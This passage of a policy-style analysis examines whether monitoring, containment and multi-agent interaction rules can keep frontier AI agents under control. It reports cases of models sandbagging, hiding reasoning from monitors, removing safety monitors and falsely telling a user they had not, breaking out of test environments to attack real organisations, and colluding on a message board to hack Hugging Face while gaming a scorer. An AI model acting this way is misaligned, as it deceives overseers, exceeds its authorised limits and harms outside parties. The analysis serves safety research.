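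| Reasoning shows awareness of a test (OpenAI, replayed coding tasks) | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Flags at severity 3 or above (OpenAI, same tasks) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The March figure of 0.3% is not directly comparable with these figures, because longer reasoning is harder to control. GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% when tested at the same length as the first row. The third row shows how many minutes a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, but an increase of more than eightfold from one model to the next is still hard to dismiss.

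These abilities already affect monitors. Astra writes less reasoning than its predecessor and more often writes none, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning finds less evidence. Most of this difference disappears when Astra reasons at length. OpenAI also instructed Astra to secretly commit sabotage during ordinary coding work. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt, but the company's regular system sometimes gave attempts too low a priority to page the security team.

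The result for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was much worse. OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. That also weakens any argument that uses test scores to show a model is incapable of something dangerous.

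There is still a limit to what Astra can hide. OpenAI gave it competition maths problems that it could solve only by reasoning in writing, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor with a full view always noticed. Complicated schemes probably still leave traces, then, though simpler ones may not. As models learn to do more without writing, they will be able to hide more complicated schemes, and competition maths is only a rough guide to how complicated sabotage can be before it leaves traces.

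In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, though they call their measures imperfect. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training could also do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over what it wrote. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and doing more without written reasoning. It also mentions reports that Astra uses an architecture that can do more work internally before it writes each word. If those reports are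 right, METR's technical reason for confidence in March is weaker for newer models.

Better text prediction is one of the main reasons developers scale models, but it seems to weaken one of their best monitoring tools. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes control can replace a pause.

### Whether models behave the same when nobody is watching

Developers estimate a monitor's miss rate from staged cases and judge a model's character mostly from tests and observed work. Both are weak evidence about unobserved work if the model acts differently there. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after the company, working with the outside evaluator Apollo Research, trained its o3 model to avoid them. The researchers cautioned that some of the improvement might be due to models' growing ability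 to recognise tests.

Before the release, Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra over three days. At one of the highest reasoning settings, the model wrote in 41% of samples that it was probably being tested, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 51%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The replayed coding tasks raised far less suspicion of testing, presumably because they resembled normal work, but still more than the 0.76% in the original conversations.

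All these figures come from reading what the model wrote. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that Astra's true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its thinking. Evaluation awareness therefore also becomes harder to measure as reasoning becomes less readable.

Telling a model that its reasoning is monitored can also change that reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of them.

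A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the setting might be fake. The result is less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised the simulation. But models from other companies have mistaken real systems for simulated ones before going out of bounds, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is being tested could still do real damage.

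OpenAI partly addressed test awareness in its own comparison. When it left out every task in which either model had shown awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays were also fairly realistic. When a judging model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the replay 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Neither check rules out the possibility that a model recognised tests without showing it.

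A company could also accept that a model behaves well only when observed, and always observe it. This approach depends heavily on monitoring coverage, which failed at OpenAI in October.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during internal coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the first case to 3 October, when an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts. In the second, on 6 October, an agent running on Astra removed a safety monitor from a program and then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

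OpenAI did not give either incident its top severity rating, and no safeguard stopped either agent automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). In the first case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. Its coverage and miss rate might have looked excellent at the time. In the second case, the program lost its coverage altogether. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, the company could still monitor the agents but not the software they had launched.

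The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. But the company had no satisfying explanation and planned to test for a specific tendency to avoid monitoring. An over-persistent agent that removes a monitor will probably just continue its task, while one that wanted to avoid monitoring might take advantage of the gap. In either case, the company can no longer monitor part of its own systems.

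The episode also illustrates that a clean test result guarantees little. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra had finished training, the model never tried to get round a refusal by Auto-review, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. OpenAI had cautioned that such a result did not establish how Astra would behave in other settings. About a month after the release, an Astra agent removed a monitor without being asked to.

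### Widening, speeding up and testing the monitors

Defenders of control can answer that these are faults in young systems and developers have repaired many of them quickly. In July, OpenAI suspended access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that its tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

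Coverage has improved since then. OpenAI previously monitored its employees' coding agents and many of its largest training runs. By September it was monitoring all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including in tests and training, and it paused any work that did not yet comply. It extended similar monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant computing power.

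Monitoring is also moving closer to when agents act. After the October cases, OpenAI specifically instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for how each category of work is monitored, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. That would be an improvement, because agents would then stop when there is a gap in monitoring instead of running unseen.

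Testing is harder because companies mostly use their own models as monitors, and a model that would sabotage its developer might also cover for a copy of itself. 80,000 Hours argues that this practice is more reasonable than it sounds, because a company can mix staged misbehaviour into the monitor's workload and check whether the monitor reports it. As of May, companies were mostly not doing this at scale because they did not yet consider such collusion a current problem. A colluding monitor that could recognise the staged cases would still pass by reporting them, so this test too depends on evaluation awareness staying low.

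There is much less evidence that miss rates have fallen. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read only reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a few tests, this was because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, Astra was worse at hiding a violation, but OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that monitoring reasoning alone has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, though he acknowledges that monitors which also see actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now.

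Developers might be able to train readable reasoning back in. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its eventual answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one, which is the danger Casper and Mindermann warned of. The method improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is promising, but the method encourages a model to write down its reasoning without making it need to, so a model might still be able to conceal some of it.

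OpenAI is also looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model writes. It has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, as saying in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". On that view, monitoring can improve enough to support more capable models, but only if developers slow down in the meantime.

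## Keeping agents contained

Containment can work even when nobody recognises bad behaviour. An agent with no connection to the internet cannot send stolen files there, even if every monitor misses the attempt. Containment can therefore back up monitoring, as long as the limits are in place and the agent can still do its job.

### Four limits and what they cost

Developers can run agents on isolated machines, often virtual ones, and limit their permissions and internet access. They can also require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending a payment.

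These limits barely hinder work that requires no outside access, as with Carlini's compiler. But an agent that maintains an online shop has to install software, read live orders and change the shop's code, and each of these tasks requires an exception to the limits.

To install software, the agent needs access to a public repository or to a company server that holds approved copies. The company server is safer, but many agents will share it, so a weakness in it affects all of them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) traces the failure of OpenAI's containment before the Hugging Face break-in partly to a shared server of this kind. To read live orders, the agent needs access to customers' details, and some of the text it reads will come from strangers, who can plant instructions in it.

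Letting an agent change code probably weakens containment the most. Even if the agent never leaves its isolated machine, its code will run on the shop's servers, with the shop's permissions, long after the agent has finished.

Human approval helps only if there are few enough requests for people to consider each one. Suppose one in 100 of the million monthly runs in the earlier examples involves an irreversible action. At five minutes each, the 10,000 approvals would take more than 800 hours a month, or full-time work for about five people. With only ten serious attempts a month, at least 999 of every 1,000 requests would be harmless, and the approvers would soon get used to saying yes.

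A company can therefore have a very strong safety case for a sealed agent that few customers would pay for, but a much weaker one for the agents it most wants to run.

Isolating a model during safety testing may also lead testers to underestimate what it can do. AISI left the internet on during a cybersecurity exercise in July so that agents had the kind of resources a capable human attacker would have. It ran seven models on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems but did not protect people outside.

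### Tests that were online by mistake

AISI knew that its agents were online, but Anthropic did not know that some of its own were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the filters that normally stop Claude from carrying out cyberattacks.

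To find these cases, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it used AI agents for the search, and they missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across those later, while assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that there was no fifth break-in, though it depends on Claude recognising one. However, the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Raftari concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence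 unless the company can show that its records were complete.

The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
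- An internal research model broke into accounts at unrelated organisations, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- The early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too much, because it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had originally decided to stop its attack, but in reruns it usually continued, so the original decision may have been lucky.

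The company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however let them continue, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. It considered both problems more severe forms of faults it already knew about. It found no coordination between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide anything.

Anthropic also believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. If so, the planned containment was strong enough for these models, but the company wrongly believed it was in place. A safety case for those tests would have included the claim that the agents had no internet access, and staged attacks on a properly sealed copy of the environment would have supported that claim.

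In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that, like Anthropic's, had an unintended internet connection. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access. Raftari concludes that developers have to verify a boundary while the agent is running, and cannot rely on having designed it correctly. Part of this is easy, because a program inside the test environment can keep trying to reach an outside address, and the run can end automatically if it succeeds.

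Another precaution is to give agents an acceptable way to give up. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that configuration errors in AISI's exercise sometimes led agents to wrongly believe that the task had no permitted solution. Raftari argues that an agent in that position is more likely to test its limits and needs permission to report that it is stuck.

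### When the barrier and the monitor fail together

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The result for Mythos 5 illustrates why developers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. The monitor that reviews logs after the fact flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%, even though monitors usually do better when they can read a model's reasoning.

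The barrier was missing because people wrongly believed the environment was sealed, and much the same mistake would have led the monitor to classify the attack as acceptable.

New monitors that Anthropic had built to block escapes from isolated environments did better, reliably catching this kind of behaviour. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would block much of the legitimate work. The test therefore lacked some of the safeguards that would have compensated for the open connection.

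Anthropic's newer models are also less reckless. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even if the 30% figure is accurate, it is much too high to make containment optional.

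Raftari reports that after the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It then strengthened isolation and added checks before each test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped.

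### AISI's hardest simulated network

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests did not require any model to defeat a well-built barrier. AISI's December results are better evidence about whether a model could do so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

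AISI gave the models a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and no human help. The internet was off.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. In April, the best model AISI had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, finished a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models succeeded every time on a much harder network.

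Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one standard Windows protection was off, the software lacked the latest updates, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

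The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

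Some of these limits matter less for containment than for predicting attacks by outsiders. A company's own agent already works inside the network, often with login details, so the accidental head start was similar to the access it normally has. Disabled safeguards are also realistic for some internal work, since AISI and Anthropic both test models that way.

The absence of defenders matters much more. An alert security team might have stopped all of those runs, but AISI has no results yet on whether one would. The team would have to be quick. When METR's David Rein played a rogue agent at Anthropic, he expected staff to catch such an agent within days, or weeks at most. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, and the fastest took just over five. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that after-the-fact review would often come too late to protect a barrier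 from a model this capable.

### What rising ability does to a barrier

Virtual machines, firewalls and login systems are software, and large programs almost always contain undiscovered mistakes. These systems can also be misconfigured, as in Anthropic's tests. They contain an agent only as long as it cannot find and exploit one of these mistakes. More capable agents can find more of them, so the same barrier becomes weaker as agents improve.

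In the earlier numerical example, a barrier that let through 10% of attempts led to one breach about every five months. If a new model beats the same barrier in 30% of attempts, a breach would happen about every seven weeks. The developer's old test results were correct at the time but would no longer apply.

AISI measures models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and later models exceeded its projections again. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Task length does not translate directly into the share of attempts that beat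 a given barrier, but a developer who tests its barriers once a year is clearly testing them too rarely.

Well-defended software can still withstand attacks by current models. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A developer might therefore still be able to build a barrier that today's models cannot beat. It would be less sure that the barrier could stop the next model, especially as OpenAI could not rule out, even before Astra's release, that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

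Developers can use the same ability to strengthen their barriers. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Defenders have important advantages because they can read all of their own code, search it before the agent starts work, and remove anything the agent doesn't need, but the agent needs only one mistake that they missed.

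The defenders also need a model that is about as good at finding flaws in the barrier as the agent they want to contain. When a company has just trained its most capable model, that model may be the only one good enough, and if it is misaligned, it might not report a flaw it could use to escape. The company can search with an older model that it trusts more, but the older model will probably miss some flaws that the new one could find. This makes a small, simple barrier more attractive than a large one, because there is less to check.

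### What a perfect barrier would leave open

Some defenders of control argue that a formally verified barrier, meaning software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, would hold however capable the agent became. If developers could build a practical one, they would no longer have to find mistakes in that software before the agent did. That would be a large improvement, but the barrier would protect only against attacks on the software the proof covers.

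A proof that the barrier works correctly would not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, because even a perfect barrier will allow internet traffic if somebody sets it to. Developers would still need to check that the barrier's settings, and everything connected to it, matched what they intended.

An agent can also get through a barrier by persuading the people who control it. In AISI's July exercise, some agents tried to deceive real people without being instructed to. AISI wrote that such deception had been "largely theoretical" until recently. Those agents were online, but an isolated agent can still write to its users, and may learn more about them than they expect. In April AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment had named the organisation running it, identified one of its operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the organisation's research,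 despite measures AISI had taken to prevent this. An agent that knows who it is dealing with can more easily write a convincing request for wider access, and the person who approves irreversible actions is an obvious target.

The agent's ordinary work also passes through the barrier, because that work is the reason for running the agent. Even a proven barrier would let through flawed work as readily as good work, including a code change with a subtle flaw, safety research done with too little effort, or poor advice on how to train the next model. Several of the pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's Risk Report involve flawed work like this, and stopping them requires somebody to judge the work's quality.

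Developers can restrict what an agent can output so that there is less to judge. For example, a sealed agent that looks for mathematical proofs could be allowed to output only a proof that a simple program can check. People could then use the result without trusting the agent. Carlini's compiler is harder to check. Tests can show that it compiles Linux correctly, but they would probably not reveal a flaw that an agent had hidden on purpose. No such test exists for research strategy or business advice, so the barrier offers little protection and developers depend on whoever reviews the work.

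## Rules for groups of agents

Monitoring and containment mostly deal with agents one at a time. But a group can do harm even when every member has passed its own tests, so interaction rules, which govern what passes between agents, also matter.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when Carlini's 16 agents overwrote each other's fixes. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two agents bargaining for rival companies might each serve their own side faithfully and still lose a deal both companies wanted. Better alignment would not help much there, because the companies' interests differ.

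Agents collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete or to check each other. They may not need to exchange messages to do this. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by observing the market.

Some of these failures don't show up when an agent is studied alone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines AI agents that draw on a shared reserve. A withdrawal helps the agent that makes it, but similar withdrawals by several agents can empty the reserve and leave all of them worse off. Suppose the reserve holds 100 units and gains 20 a day, and ten agents need two units a day each. The reserve stays at 100 units if each agent takes only what it needs, but it is empty in five days if each takes four units to be safe. A developer who tested one agent alone would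 miss the problem, because a single agent taking four units a day would not drain the reserve.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make group failures more likely, including private information, competitive pressure and feedback between systems that adapt to one another. The network connecting the agents is probably the most important condition for control, since a discovery by one agent can reach all the others. In the earlier example of the barrier and the monitor, sharing a single gap raised the expected number of breaches about fivefold.

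Groups can also have abilities that no member has. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds the news and company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator writes the report. None of them could have produced it alone. A developer who shows that no single agent can do something dangerous has therefore not shown that the group can't. This is a problem for inability arguments, the part of Anthropic's case that METR found most convincing.

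Casper and Mindermann accordingly advise companies to test for group behaviour even when they have judged each agent safe. That requires a lot of testing, because ten kinds of agent can form 45 different pairs and more than 1,000 different groups, not counting multiple copies of the same agent. Evidence from real deployments about agents on the same model failing together was also still limited when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February.

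### What designers can require

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that human-level general AI might first appear as a network of specialised agents rather than a single system. They want these agents to trade inside a controlled market, with rules similar to those of a financial exchange. A company could apply most of the same rules to agents it runs itself.

**Verifiable identity** gives each agent a credential that others can check and the agent cannot forge. Tomašev and colleagues would list the credentials in a central directory and tie each one to a legal owner, who would also be responsible for any agents that agent created. Investigators could then trace an action to an agent and its owner. An agent could not return under a new name after a ban or pose as many agents. The rule works only if agents cannot steal each other's credentials and every system worth using refuses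 agents without one.

Identity also makes penalties possible. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The threat of losing the deposit should motivate the owner, but it would do little to restrain an agent pursuing its own aim, especially one whose run was about to end.

**Limited delegation** means that an agent can pass on only the permissions it has, and preferably fewer. In the proposed market, each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and records the agent can use. This should prevent an agent with few permissions from getting one with more to act for it, assuming that software enforces the limit. If the agents themselves decide whether an instruction is authorised, another agent may be able to persuade them to accept one that isn't.

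**Approved channels** confine communication to places that people can monitor. Tomašev and colleagues would divide the market into sections and put a slow, closely watched gateway between them, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data. A dangerous discovery would then spread slowly or not at all. This works only if the agents have no other way to communicate, which is hard to ensure because almost anything that one agent can change and another can see, such as a file, a calendar entry or a price, can carry a message.

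**Separation of duties** means splitting an action between agents, as a bank splits approval of a payment by requiring two signatures. The agent that writes a piece of code does not also approve it, so one bad agent cannot complete a harmful action alone. This works only if the second agent is independent of the first, so a company would do better to use two different models than two copies of one, and to have a person approve the most serious decisions.

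**Caps on numbers and spending** limit the size and speed of a failure, even if nobody understands its cause. Tomašev and colleagues suggest quotas on computing power that tighten automatically when, for instance, an agent starts creating new agents unusually quickly. They also suggest tiny charges on each interaction, so that flooding other agents with requests costs something. But a cap has to apply to the whole group, because a thousand agents with modest budgets may be able to pool them into a very large one.

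The last tool is **a way to stop the whole group**. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and the proposed market would have a graded version. A mild warning sign would slow some agents down, while a severe one would halt all but essential activity. To stop a group reliably, the operator must track every task that one agent has passed to another, or the delegated work will carry on. The operator must also be willing to stop the group, which is easier if restarting is safe and easy, so the proposal includes procedures for resuming work after a false alarm.

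Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group governed like this might be easier to control than a single powerful system, because people can observe and regulate what agents do to each other, while nobody can fully inspect a model's internal reasoning. This is probably the best argument that interaction rules could partly replace a pause, but it holds only if the agents interact where the designers expect them to.

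They acknowledge other difficulties. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but agents could also escape through any channel that lets it do so. Human reviewers could face more requests than they can check. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. The scheme's layers protect each other only if they fail for largely different reasons, as with the barrier and the monitor.

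### Who can enforce the rules

A company that owns every agent in a system can impose all these rules immediately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this singular governance. The framework also covers two harder settings, in which each organisation has progressively less control. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, and none of them can act alone over the whole system. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority.

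A company cannot cap or shut down its rivals' agents. Rules that cover several companies need an agreement between competitors and some way to check that everyone is keeping it, and so does a coordinated pause. Interaction rules therefore avoid the political difficulties of a pause only when they apply within a single company.

Rules may also come too late. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes between agent economies that people design and ones that arise spontaneously, and between sealed and permeable ones. Designers can write rules in advance for an economy they are building, but a spontaneous one can form before anyone writes rules for it. In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had been hosting a spontaneous economy inside its own research systems, even though it owned every agent there and could impose any rule.

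### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. The set includes 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access, but all the agents got software packages from the same internal server.

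*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found each other on a message board that some of them had improvised on this server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

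The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using a message board; they let the test run continue |
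| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the server offline, and rebuilding it erases the board |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 10 July | An agent posts login details for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
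| 19 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI and gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

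### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board at least twice before the attack. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. They treated the episode as a break-in on one server. Their teams blocked the weaknesses they had found, withdrew a login that many agents had been sharing, and cleared the tests to resume two days later.

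This removed the messages but did not stop the behaviour. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and its agents had a new one running about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began with legitimate training in teamwork. It trains models to divide work through an approved collaboration tool, and some of them apparently learned to look for collaborators even when the tool was switched off. The rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the research model.

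Later agents could also use what earlier ones had learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless somebody had also removed that material.

Monitoring should have caught the activity on the board, but OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for these tests. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

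OpenAI's claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it in hindsight, after improving its monitoring on this same kind of behaviour, and the outside investigators' terms did not let them assess safeguards. An alarm did go off on 27 June, and staff correctly traced it to agents using a message board during a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

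### How the group organised itself

The new board began with an agent asking for help on an impossible task. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. They could soon get correct answers to any task without doing the hacking it required. However, they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got each answer. They then worked mostly on fooling that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

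OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

One agent became the main coordinator and sent out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. These experiments gave the group information that a lone agent could not have obtained, because it could not have continued after the first one.

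More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, but carried on because their peers were doing it. Some refused and left. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

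All of the failures that Hammond and colleagues describe occurred. Agents colluded when they should have worked separately, duplicated each other's work, and fought over shared resources, with some ignoring others' requests to pause. The group was not obviously efficient. It never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They did think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

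The incident also tested some of the assumptions behind the interaction rules. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised it. Limits on delegation that depend on an agent's own judgement are clearly weak if a message from an unfamiliar agent can override them. The caps on computing did not limit the group either. Each run had its own budget, but agents pooled their work across runs, and those nearly out of budget became useful as volunteers for risky experiments.

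### What the investigators could see

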